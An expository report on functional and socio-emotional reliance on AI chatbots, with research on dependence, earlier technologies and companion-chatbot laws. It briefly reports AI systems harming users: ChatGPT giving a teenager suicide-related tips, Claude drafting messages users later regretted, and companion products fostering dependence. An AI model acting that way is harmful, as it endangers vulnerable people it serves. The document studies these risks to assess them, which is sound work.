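# Functional and socio-emotional reliance on AI chatbots: using the distinction to assess dependence risks in companion products

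## What the distinction means and who has to apply it

People rely on AI chatbots in two broad ways. Functional reliance is using a chatbot to complete tasks, find information or make decisions. Socio-emotional reliance is turning to one for comfort, company, help managing feelings, or a relationship. The distinction matters mainly in work on dependence, which is reliance so strong that losing access to the chatbot causes distress or poorer functioning.

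Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold open-ended conversations on almost any topic. Some are companion products, designed or marketed for a continuing social or emotional relationship, such as Replika and Character.AI, which researchers often study. Others, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose assistants offered for many kinds of task, though some people also use them for company. Only a minority of people use chatbots for emotional reasons, but such use is not rare. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship, and 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used them for emotional support or advice.

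*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) gives drafting emails and translating text as examples of functional reliance, and expecting comfort, approval or friendship as examples of socio-emotional reliance. A student who has a chatbot outline every essay relies on it functionally, while someone who tells it about a bad day to get to sleep relies on it socio-emotionally.

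The distinction, though, depends on the user's purpose rather than the topic. Someone who asks for help answering a sister's angry message may want help with the writing or may want somebody on their side, and could type the same words in either case. Users don't always make this distinction either. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 what dependence on AI meant to them. They identified a theme they called delegation, which included handing over the soothing of one's own feelings as well as schoolwork and decisions.

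### One distinction, several names

Papers name the two kinds of reliance differently. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) call them instrumental dependency and relationship dependency in their questionnaire, *LLM-D12*. Coşkun Aslan's team later translated it into Turkish, and their paper calls the second kind "relational". Yankouskaya and colleagues also describe an earlier scale by Li and colleagues, who used the terms functional and existential dependence. OpenAI writes of "emotional reliance", and *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) uses "affective bonding".

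These terms are not exact synonyms. "Existential" covers a person's sense of identity as well as comfort and company. Relationship dependency, as Yankouskaya and colleagues define it, means treating the model as some kind of social partner. A person who uses a chatbot to calm down, much as others use a breathing exercise, is socio-emotionally reliant but would hardly count as relationally dependent. Yankouskaya and colleagues also state that dependency in their sense need not indicate dysfunction, so a high score on their scale does not by itself show that someone is worse off.

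### Use, reliance, attachment, dependence and harm

Frequent use, reliance, attachment (an emotional bond with a particular chatbot), dependence, and harm are different things, and each can occur without the next. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them as one.

Frequent use is the easiest sign to count, but it can occur without either kind of reliance. Someone who plays out a detective story with a chatbot every night uses it heavily, but not for help or comfort, and might be just as happy reading a novel. Frequency is still a clue, because in the survey by Milton and colleagues, the 74 people who agreed that they were dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups. But these people had labelled themselves, so the result may reflect what young adults associate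 with the word "dependent" as much as any underlying condition.

People often rely on a chatbot without being attached to it. A tenant who has a chatbot translate every letter from the landlord relies on it but feels nothing for it. Emotional reliance can also occur without attachment. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a person may repeatedly use a chatbot to settle their feelings without ever thinking of it as a relationship.

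A user can be attached to a chatbot without depending on it. A retired man might say goodnight to his Replika character every evening and be fond of it, yet not mind when the app goes down for a week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated attachment and dependence separately in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the team worked. A language model scored each conversation for attachment and for "reliance and dependency", on separate scales from none to severe. Mild attachment meant pleasant routines in a user whose self-worth did not depend on them. Moderate dependency meant difficulty functioning without the AI, and distress when it was unavailable. The weak point of this method is that the model rated one conversation at a time. Dependence shows in what happens when the chatbot is gone, and a transcript includes that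 only if the user mentions it.

Dependence can be harmless. An office worker with dyslexia might be unable to get through the day's correspondence without a chatbot, but do the job better with it than before. Sharma and colleagues make a related point about lost skills, that a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS is no less able to live as he wants. But this sort of dependence stays harmless only while somebody else keeps the service running. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, traces how platform constraints, privacy practices and corporate control can turn an emotional attachment into a technical and economic dependence, and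 so recommends portable data and support for leaving.

Harm can occur without any of the other four. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". One such message is enough to cause harm. The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way in 0.018% of conversations. They treat this figure as a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

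The five are still related. In the same data, conversations rated higher for attachment or dependency were also more likely to carry a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The terms need to stay separate because an assessor who defines dependence as frequent use, or harm as attachment, cannot find out whether one leads to the other. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, reserve "emotional overreliance" for socio-emotional reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, and they record harm separately.

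### Who has to classify, and what follows from it

Three groups have to make these judgements in practice: safety teams at the companies that build chatbots, evaluators outside those companies, and regulators.

OpenAI is the best-documented developer. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) set out a scheme that separates healthy engagement from concerning use, such as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A good deal followed from having that category:

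- **Tests.** OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The test, as OpenAI describes it in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the safety document published with a model), checks for replies that break its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment.
- **Safeguards.** The company trained the model to encourage real-world connection when a user expresses a preference for talking to AI over people.
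- **Reporting.** It published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, the updated model complied with the desired behaviour 97% of the time, against 50% for the version before it.

The scheme concerns attachment that harms the rest of a person's life, but the 0.15% estimate covers heightened attachment whether or not it does harm, so it is not the share of users being harmed. It also leaves out functional reliance. The three areas OpenAI chose for this work were severe mental health symptoms, self-harm and emotional reliance, so a user who could no longer make a decision without ChatGPT, but felt no bond with it, would not appear in the count.

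The category has since become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists emotional reliance among six areas in which the company tests the model's behaviour with users under 18. The model should not present itself to those users as a substitute for real-world relationships, and it should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships for users of any age.

Outside evaluators mostly cannot see a company's users, but they can test its models. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, built a benchmark from 1,576 real counselling conversations and collected 42,230 replies from five leading language models for clinical experts and other reviewers to judge. The institute's *When AI helps too much* describes the fault it was looking for as replies that may encourage over-reliance when they should support the person's own reflection. This fault is hard to classify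 as either functional or socio-emotional reliance because the conversations are emotional, but the worry is that the model does the user's thinking, which is what people usually fear from functional reliance.

Regulators classify products first. China's rules on "human-like interaction services", which took effect on 15 July 2026 according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, include specific requirements on emotional dependency. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer emotional care or companionship. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* notes exemptions for work assistants and for services in education and research, so a provider's duties depend on how its product is classified. Under an earlier draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported, providers also had to assess users' emotions and their level of dependence on the product, and to intervene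 in extreme cases.

Adam's Law, signed in California on 10 September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators must also assess risks to children before releasing new products (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). For that assessment, the developer's safety team has to decide what counts as a dependence risk before anyone has used the product.

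### Ana, Ben and Chi

Three invented people, all users of the same companion app, make the difficulty concrete.

Ana has a chatbot make her decisions and draft her messages. She is uneasy when she has to decide something alone. She feels nothing for the chatbot and would readily switch to a better one.

Ben confides in a chatbot most evenings and calls it a friend. He sees his other friends as often as he did before he installed it.

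Chi began with homework help, and now turns to the app whenever something is upsetting. Chi has stopped calling friends.

A log of how often each of them opens the app could look the same for all three. Sorted by the terms above, they come apart:

| | Main reliance | Attachment | Dependence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Functional | None | Possible: uneasy without it | None visible yet |
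| Ben | Socio-emotional | Yes | Unknown until he loses access | None visible |
| Chi | Functional at first, now socio-emotional | Likely | Likely | Possible: has lost touch with friends |

An assessor who looks for affection towards the chatbot will flag Ben and miss Ana, although Ana is the one who shows some sign of finding it hard to do without. Chi is a case of drift, a change over time in what a person uses a chatbot for. A single check in the first month would have recorded a student doing homework. It is still unclear whether Chi stopped calling friends because of the app or turned to the app because the friendships were already failing.

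Real users resemble these three, and some resemble more than one. One participant in the survey by Milton and colleagues reported needing to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, like Ana, and feeling obliged to talk to one to feel better when anxious, like Chi. Of the 74 who considered themselves dependent, only five gave companionship as a reason for their use. People can evidently come to rely emotionally on a tool they adopted for something else.

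The value of the distinction depends on three remaining questions. Does it describe real differences between users, or do most people who rely heavily on a chatbot do so in both ways? Does knowing which kind of reliance a person has help predict harm better than knowing only their frequency of use and their circumstances? And should the distinction determine the risk class of a product like this one, and therefore which tests and safeguards it must have?

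## What research on earlier technologies found when it separated use by purpose

Researchers asked similar questions long before chatbots, first about small children and their mothers, then about television, the internet, smartphones and social media. Each time, some proposed dividing reliance by what people wanted from it. These divisions often described real differences in behaviour but were much less successful at predicting who would end up worse off. The reasons matter for any risk assessment built on a similar division.

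### Dependent children and habitual viewers

Many American psychologists of the 1940s and 1950s thought a child's dependency was a drive, somewhat like hunger, acquired because the mother's presence accompanied food and relief. Ainsworth (1969) reviewed this work in *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment*. If dependency were a single drive, children who sought more physical contact should also have sought more attention, approval and help. The correlations were lower than the theory required, and help-seeking was only weakly related to the rest.

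In 1955, Glen Heathers separated instrumental dependence (needing someone's help to get something done) from emotional dependence (wanting the person for their own sake). He argued that a baby learns to get its mother to do things for it well before it wants her for her own sake, so a request for help is not a sign of emotional dependence. His distinction is close to the modern one between functional and socio-emotional reliance. Researchers had good reason to adopt the earlier distinction, because their data did not fit a single scale. But the evidence was limited, since most of the studies observed nursery-school children with teachers and playmates at one point in time, while the theory was about infants and their mothers.

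Researchers continued to treat help-seeking separately, but the broader concept of dependency lost support. By 1963 another reviewer, Willard Hartup, doubted that it was a single thing. Ainsworth, following John Bowlby, preferred to study attachment. In the learning theorists' account, a dependent child wants comfort or praise and will accept it from anyone, whereas an attachment is to a particular person and survives absence. Ainsworth also warned against taking more clinging as a sign of a stronger attachment. Brief isolation, anxiety and stress all make a child cling more, but the attachment may only have become more anxious.

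The warning applies to companion products too. If a user's messages double during a bad month, the increase reflects the bad month and may not be evidence of anything about the user's bond with the companion.

Media researchers used a different division, between ritualised and instrumental viewing. In *Ritualized and Instrumental Television Viewing* (1984), Alan Rubin asked people how well various reasons described their own viewing, and compared their answers with how much and what kinds of television they watched. Ritualised viewers watched out of habit, to relax or to fill time. They watched more and were fonder of television itself. Instrumental viewers chose particular programmes for their content, usually information. Rubin did not treat these as two types of people, since the same person might switch on the television for the news and then leave it on all evening.

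This distinction resembles Heathers's but divides uses differently. In this research, companionship tended to count as ritualised use, along with boredom and habit. A viewer who kept the television on for company was therefore classed with one who left it on out of habit.

Internet use was harder to sort into the two types, because the internet connected users to real people. Papacharissi and Rubin (2000), in *Predictors of Internet Use*, surveyed 279 students in an introductory communication class and sorted their reasons for going online into five groups. Information seeking was the most popular and fitted the instrumental type well. A second group, interpersonal utility, fitted neither type. It included statements about belonging to a group and meeting new people, but also about getting more points of view and telling others what to do. Writing to friends and family, which most people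 would call social, was in a separate group with cheapness and convenience.

Still, the interpersonal motive was the strongest predictor of affinity, meaning how much the internet mattered to the student, with a standardised coefficient of 0.32 (0 would mean no relation once the other predictors are taken into account). It also predicted time online, but weakly, at 0.17, in an analysis that explained only 7% of the differences between students. Students who found face-to-face conversation unrewarding or frightening were more likely to go online for interpersonal reasons. Purpose was therefore a better predictor of affinity than of time online, neither of which is a harm.

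Research in this tradition relies on people's own accounts of why they do things, which is a general weakness. A First Look, the companion site to a textbook on communication theory, lists this among the standard criticisms. It is a particular problem for ritualised use, because someone acting from habit may have no reason in mind to report.

### From the purpose of internet use to its place in a person's life

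Clinicians had a different concern, that some people couldn't stop using the internet. In *A Cognitive-Behavioral Model of Pathological Internet Use* (2001), Richard Davis distinguished two forms of pathological use. In the specific form, which is more task-like, a person depends on one thing available online, such as gambling or pornography, and would probably have the same problem without the internet. In the generalised form, the person depends on being online itself, drifting between chat rooms and email with no clear aim. Davis linked this form to isolation and a lack of social support, and argued that lonely people get something online that is hard to find elsewhere. The paper was theoretical and presented no new data.

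In *Preference for Online Social Interaction* (2003), Scott Caplan measured the social half of this distinction. He proposed that some people come to feel safer, more capable and more at ease with others online than in person. In his survey of undergraduates, the lonelier and more depressed students held this preference more strongly, and students who held it more strongly reported more bad consequences from their internet use. He surveyed everyone only once, so the data are consistent with his theory that loneliness leads to the preference and the preference to trouble, but they can't establish that order. His choice of variable seems valuable because he asked whether students preferred to socialise online, rather than how much they did so. Ben, who confides in the companion app and sees his friends as often as before, would score low on a chatbot version of that question, which a count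 of his intimate conversations would not show.

Daniel Kardefelt-Winther (2014) objected to looking for an illness behind heavy use. His compensatory theory, as Elhai, Hall and Levine (2017) summarise it in *Types of Smartphone Usage and Relations with Problematic Smartphone Behaviors*, starts from the person's circumstances. When something goes wrong in their life, they go online to make the bad feelings more bearable. Heavy use is then a consequence of the trouble and need not involve a disorder. On this account, an assessor cannot draw conclusions from the purpose of use alone. The assessor also has to know the person's circumstances, because a man who plays a game to escape a dull evening is in a different situation from one whose marriage is ending.

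Relief of this kind can have a cost later. *Perceived social support and social/non-social problematic smartphone use among Chinese university students* gives the usual extension of the theory, in which escaping a problem online brings short-term comfort and then excessive dependence. But why should something that works as comfort turn into something a person can't control? The best-known attempt at an answer is the I-PACE model, which Matthias Brand and colleagues published in 2016. The name stands for Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution, where "execution" means the mental control that lets people stop themselves. Take a shy student who plays an online game:

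1. She starts with certain vulnerabilities, such as anxiety or impulsiveness, and with reasons for liking this game in particular.
2. Something prompts her to think of it. This may be a notification, or a bad mood after a seminar in which she said nothing.
3. She feels an urge to play and expects that playing will help.
4. Whether she gives in depends on her self-control at that moment, which stress tends to weaken.
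5. Playing rewards her in two ways: it is fun (the model calls this gratification) and it takes the bad mood away (compensation). Both rewards strengthen the expectation she had at step 3, so the next bad mood leads to the game more quickly.
6. After many rounds the fun fades while the relief matters more, and her control over the urge gets weaker. In the end she plays mostly to stop feeling bad, and some of what she feels bad about is the playing.

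The model explains how a purpose can change while the activity stays the same. The game and a record of her hours could look the same in the first month and the last, even if she had shifted from playing for pleasure to playing for relief. Chi's shift from homework to comfort, by contrast, left traces in what Chi typed.

The evidence for I-PACE is weaker than the model's detail suggests. Its later steps describe change within one person over time, which a one-time survey cannot test. Some of its variables also appear at more than one step. *Relationship between Anxiety and Problematic Smartphone Use in First-Year Junior High School* notes that anxiety is both a predisposition the user starts with and a reaction to stress that drives the next session. A correlation between anxiety and heavy use therefore fits I-PACE and Kardefelt-Winther's theory equally well.

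Yet the two accounts disagree about whether using a product mainly for relief suggests addiction. In I-PACE, such use marks a late stage of the process, whereas Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a behaviour should not count as an addiction if it is a way of coping. Chi turns to the app whenever something is upsetting. An assessor following I-PACE would see a warning, while one following the 2017 proposal would see an understandable response to a hard year. They could tell which reading fits by checking whether the use falls when the trouble passes. If Chi's friendships recover and the nightly conversations stop, the compensatory account fits Chi's case, but if the conversations continue after that, something like I-PACE's loop is probably sustaining them.

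### Was social use of smartphones the riskier kind?

Smartphone research offers the most direct precedent because several teams compared social use (messaging and social media) with all other phone use, which they called "process" use. Process use mainly means consuming content, such as reading news sites and watching films.

Van Deursen, Bolle and colleagues (2015) surveyed 386 people online for *Modeling habitual and addictive smartphone behavior*. Process use was a strong predictor of both habitual and addictive behaviour. People who used their phones heavily for social purposes formed habits faster, and habit in turn contributed to addictive behaviour. Social stress and poor self-regulation were also associated with addictive behaviour, but emotional intelligence was not.

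Later papers tend to shorten this result. Elhai and colleagues cite it as a finding that problematic use was related to process use and not to social use. That is fair as a description of the direct link, but a safety team that cleared social features on the strength of it would be making a mistake, since the route through habit ends in the same place. (The route itself is an inference. Van Deursen's team asked about habit and addiction in the same survey, and did not watch one turn into the other.)

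By contrast, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Blau (2016) found that social use was associated with problematic use, but process use was not. Several earlier studies, which Elhai and colleagues also review, found that problematic phone and internet users socialised far more than they consumed content. These earlier findings don't show that socialising caused the problem. If most people use their phones mainly for messaging, then most people with a phone problem will too, whatever the cause.

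Elhai and colleagues tried to resolve the contradiction by separating the symptoms of problematic use as well as the purposes of use. They recruited 309 North American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, partly because they wanted keen smartphone users. Their questionnaire divides problematic use into six groups of symptoms, including uncontrollable overuse, distress when separated from the phone, a preference for online relationships, and disturbance of daily life. They expected social use to correlate most strongly with "positive anticipation", the excitement of reaching for the phone, because each notification is a small reward.

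With age and gender controlled for, overuse was associated with process use and, less strongly, with social use. Positive anticipation was associated with both. People who did more of either kind reported less disturbance of daily life, a group of symptoms that covers trouble at work or school and health problems. People whose phones had caused them trouble may already have cut back, so this result doesn't show that phone use protects daily life. But within a single questionnaire, symptoms that resemble addiction rose with use while symptoms that amount to harm fell, and a total score would have hidden this difference.

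*Non-Social Features Of Smartphone Use Are Most Related To Depression* (Elhai, Levine and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper from the same group, looked at mental health. Anxiety was more closely associated with process use than with social use, and process use accounted for the link between anxiety and problematic use. People with more severe depression socialised less on their phones. Social use may protect people, or depressed people may withdraw from their friends on the phone as they do elsewhere. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations, and anyone assessing a companion app will face the same difficulty with loneliness.

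Social use was not reliably riskier than process use. If anything, the direct comparisons lean slightly towards process use being riskier, though each involved only a few hundred volunteers and at least one study clearly contradicts this. *A Double-Edged Impact of Social Smartphone Use on Smartphone Addiction* presents a model in which social use can contribute to addiction but can also protect people against it, partly by promoting social engagement.

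Process use is not the same as functional use, so these findings don't show that functional reliance on chatbots is the more dangerous kind. Process use covers everything that isn't social, including both looking up a train time and watching four hours of videos to avoid thinking about work. *The Psychology of Addictive Smartphone Behavior in Young Adults*, a review, reports that using a phone for relaxation or for networking with others had direct consequences for overuse, while using it to follow the news did not. Relaxation is a way of managing feelings. On that evidence, the important distinction is between using a phone to change one's mood and using it to find something out, which the social/process division does not capture.

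### Active and passive use of social media

Of these precedents, companies acted most visibly on the distinction between active use of social media (posting, commenting and sending messages) and passive use (scrolling through what others have posted).

The distinction between active and passive social media use had good early evidence. Philippe Verduyn and colleagues (2015) had students use Facebook either actively or passively for ten minutes in a laboratory, and the passive group felt worse later that day. They then prompted a second group several times a day for six days, and found that passive use came before a drop in mood while active use did not. Two years later Verduyn's team reviewed the wider literature and reached the same general view, identifying envy as the likely reason that passive use makes people feel worse. In December 2017 Facebook's own researchers repeated the distinction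 on the company's blog. A few weeks later the company applied it to a product used by some two billion people, announcing that it would change its news feed to favour interaction between friends.

Later reviews found weaker support for the distinction between active and passive use. Patti Valkenburg, Irene van Driel and Ine Beyens (2022) reviewed 40 surveys relating the two kinds of use to well-being, and most did not find the expected pattern. The surveys had also measured active and passive use in 36 different ways, so it was unclear whether they were studying the same thing. Rebecca Godard and Susan Holtzman's (2024) meta-analysis of 141 studies found some small associations in the expected direction, but most of the links it examined were negligible.

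One problem was that the categories were too coarse. "Active" use includes both congratulating a friend and starting a fight with a stranger, and "passive" use includes both envying a schoolmate's house and enjoying pictures of a dog. In 2022, Verduyn and two colleagues proposed a finer scheme that accounts for whom a message addresses and what a person is looking at. But people also differ more than any such scheme allows. Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After passive use, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest felt no different, so an average across the group would describe few of them.

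The active/passive split also classifies what people do but not why they do it, and studies of motive give a rather different picture. Milton and colleagues' review of earlier technologies cites Bonsaksen and colleagues (2023), who linked using social media to maintain relationships, supposedly a healthy, active purpose, with greater loneliness. The obvious explanation is that people who have to maintain relationships at a distance were lonelier to begin with, which fits Kardefelt-Winther's point about circumstances.

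The episode gives developers of companion products more reason to be careful about how quickly they adopt such a distinction than to reject the idea. The distinction was convenient for Facebook because it could observe posting and scrolling in its logs, and the evidence was decent when the company adopted it. Sorting chatbot conversations into "task" and "emotional" by topic is similarly convenient, and an assessor who does this also risks relying on the distinction too soon.

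### Telling heavy use from addiction

A different group of researchers worried less about kinds of use and more about mistaking enthusiasm for illness. John Charlton and Ian Danforth (2007) surveyed 442 players of *Asheron's Call*, an online role-playing game, using items based on the usual signs of behavioural addiction. The signs did not all belong together. Thinking about the game a great deal, wanting to play for longer and getting a thrill from it were common among players who were simply very keen, a condition the researchers called high engagement. Four other signs marked out addiction more specifically:

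- conflict with other people or duties
- distress when unable to play
- relapse after trying to cut down
- the game crowding out other activities

Charlton and Danforth suggested that the milder signs come earlier and that some keen players go on to develop the serious ones. If so, engagement is a risk factor as well as a source of false alarms. Their survey covered only one point in time, so it couldn't show how many players ever progress from one to the other.

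Measures of problematic use still include the mild signs. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) traces today's measures back through scales for the internet, smartphones and gaming to the diagnostic criteria for substance disorders. Its list of signs includes preoccupation and tolerance (needing more to get the same satisfaction), which Charlton and Danforth also found in people who merely loved a game. It also includes using the activity to relieve a low mood, although on the compensatory account this may simply be coping. The remaining signs, such as loss of control and declining performance at work or socially, are better indicators of harm.

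According to Joël Billieux and colleagues (2015), researchers develop such addiction scales by noticing that some people do something a lot and rewriting the criteria for drug addiction to fit it. They then find that high scorers are more anxious or impulsive, as would probably be true for almost any activity. Liam Satchell and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to spending time with friends in person. They reworded a social media addiction questionnaire to cover it and gave it to 807 people, 69% of whom met its standard for addiction.

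This result is a particular problem for anyone assessing a companion product. People think about their friends, look forward to seeing them, feel better afterwards and miss them when they are away. A questionnaire built from addiction criteria will count all of this as pathology. Ben calls the chatbot his friend, so such a scale would probably flag him for the same features that make the word apt. Friendship with a chatbot may still be worse for people than friendship with a person, but the scale can't show this, because it would have flagged Ben's human friendships too.

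Kardefelt-Winther advised calling frequent use a problem only if the person has lost control over it or it has disrupted their life, and Suh and colleagues apply this advice to chatbots. Researchers are now repeating the same argument over "ChatGPT addiction".

### Classifying by purpose after these cases

These precedents support recording the purpose of use. People differ in what they seek, and Heathers, Rubin and Caplan learned things from that difference that hours of use would not have shown. The precedents don't support automatically ranking socio-emotional reliance as higher risk than functional reliance. The closest test of such a ranking compared social with process use on smartphones, and the results were mixed.

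Relief from bad feelings is the purpose that recurs wherever people got into trouble, and both functional and socio-emotional use can provide it. Ana's use is functional, but each decision she hands over also spares her the unease of deciding alone, as step 5 of the I-PACE loop describes. Consistent with this, Suh and colleagues report that even practical motives predicted later problems among chatbot users, mainly where people had also come to use AI to manage their feelings. An assessor who files Ana under "tasks" and moves on will not ask her what happens when the app is down and she has to choose by herself.

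Assessors also need more than a label for purpose. Two questions separate users whom the label groups together: whether the user would rather do this here than with people (Caplan), and what is going on in the user's life (Kardefelt-Winther). Both are easy to add to a survey but not easy to answer from a log. The answers will also go out of date, as Chi's would have, so an assessor has to ask more than once.

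## Deciding which products need a companion assessment

The app that Ana, Ben and Chi use clearly needs a companion assessment, because its maker sells it as a companion. The decision is harder for a company with a general-purpose assistant. The company has never advertised the assistant as a friend, but some people treat it as one, and a full assessment of dependence risks takes time and money.

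An assessor can decide whether a product needs a companion assessment by looking at what the company markets it for, what it can do, or what people use it for. The marketing test takes an afternoon of reading the company's advertisements and app-store page, but the company can change the result by rewriting them. The capability test is harder to evade and works before launch. However, almost any chatbot built on a current language model can hold a warm conversation over many days, so this test would select nearly all of them. The use test most closely reflects what happens to people, but an assessor can't apply it until the product has users and somebody has studied them.

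### Where the laws draw the line

American state legislators have mostly relied on marketing and capability. New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, is closest to a marketing test. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines the covered systems as those "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". They must do so by remembering earlier sessions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. All three are required, so a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year is not covered if it never brings up the person's feelings unprompted. The law also exempts anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that its product qualifies.

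Several other proposals depend on the developer's intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) groups the GUARD Act, a federal bill, with bills in states including Oklahoma, Missouri and Florida. These bills cover chatbots designed or marketed to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines companion chatbots by their capabilities. It covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. This definition is slightly broader than New York's, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out, because it does not require the system to remember the user or give unsolicited prompts. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims adds that,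 outside the listed exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it counts as a companion.

The exemptions in California's SB 243 are narrow. One covers a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, technical assistance and some kinds of productivity work. On a literal reading, a general-purpose assistant loses this exemption once people also use it to talk about personal matters such as a divorce. Other exemptions cover video-game characters that can only discuss the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

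Other states followed in 2026, bringing the total with such laws to 12 by September, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's definition is similar to California's (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). IAPP warns that under wording like this, a customer-facing chatbot used to build brand loyalty may count as a companion. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions, which cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" and do not mention a relationship.

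New York then passed a second, much broader law. Levy's (2026) *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits certain features for users under 18 and requires providers to establish that users are adults before offering them those features. It covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A productivity tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. The new law could therefore cover a general-purpose assistant that the older law does not.

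| Law | Status in December 2026 | What brings a chatbot within it | Exemption for productivity tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force | Design that simulates a relationship in three specified ways | Yes, if the tool is primarily designed and marketed as one |
| California, SB 243 | In force | Capability to meet social needs | Only if people use it for nothing else |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Take effect in 2027 | Simulated human conversation | Business uses and other narrow functions |
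| New York, Article 48 (the 2026 law) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Ongoing, adaptive responses | Only if it cannot respond on other topics |
| China, rules on human-like interaction services | In force since July 2026 | Imitation of a human personality, with emotional care or companionship | Work assistants |

A law can define companion chatbots broadly and still exempt widely used products. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that some of the state laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots, and that the technology industry had a large part in drafting many of the bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identifies one such clause, a carve-out for web applications that could exempt companies such as Meta and Google. Of the bills it examined, only Georgia's lacked the clause. An assessor should therefore read a law's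 exemptions before its definition.

Elsewhere, most regulators don't start by treating companions as a separate category. Whatever a product is called, the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It also bans manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, where significant harm is likely. In Britain, whether the Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot depends on how the service carries content. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users build and share with one another, but this left it unclear whether private conversations with a company's own companion are covered. Australia does name AI companion chatbots in industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025, but those codes are mainly about keeping sexual and self-harm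 material from children.

### What follows from being in scope

The basic duties in the American laws have little to do with dependence. All 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. Oregon's law, for example, requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

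California's Adam's Law goes into more detail. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to companion chatbots as SB 243 defines them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing several things with a child, including "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". That item addresses socio-emotional reliance, but nothing on the list addresses functional reliance, such as a child handing over schoolwork or decisions. The law's default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day cover both kinds of reliance, because they apply whether the child is doing homework or confiding in the chatbot.

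The history of this law is another reason not to use a marketing test. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and Raine first used it for schoolwork, according to his family's lawsuit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill.

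### How much use is emotional

Emotional use of general-purpose assistants looks rare when measured as a share of messages or conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and several universities, classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning that people sought emotional support, personal advice or company. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

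Surveys of people give higher figures. Nguyen and colleagues cite a figure of 10% of US adults using chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is a share of all adults, including those who never use a chatbot, so the share among users must be higher. If half of adults use chatbots, it is 20%. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found around a fifth of ChatGPT users turn to it as a social and emotional companion.

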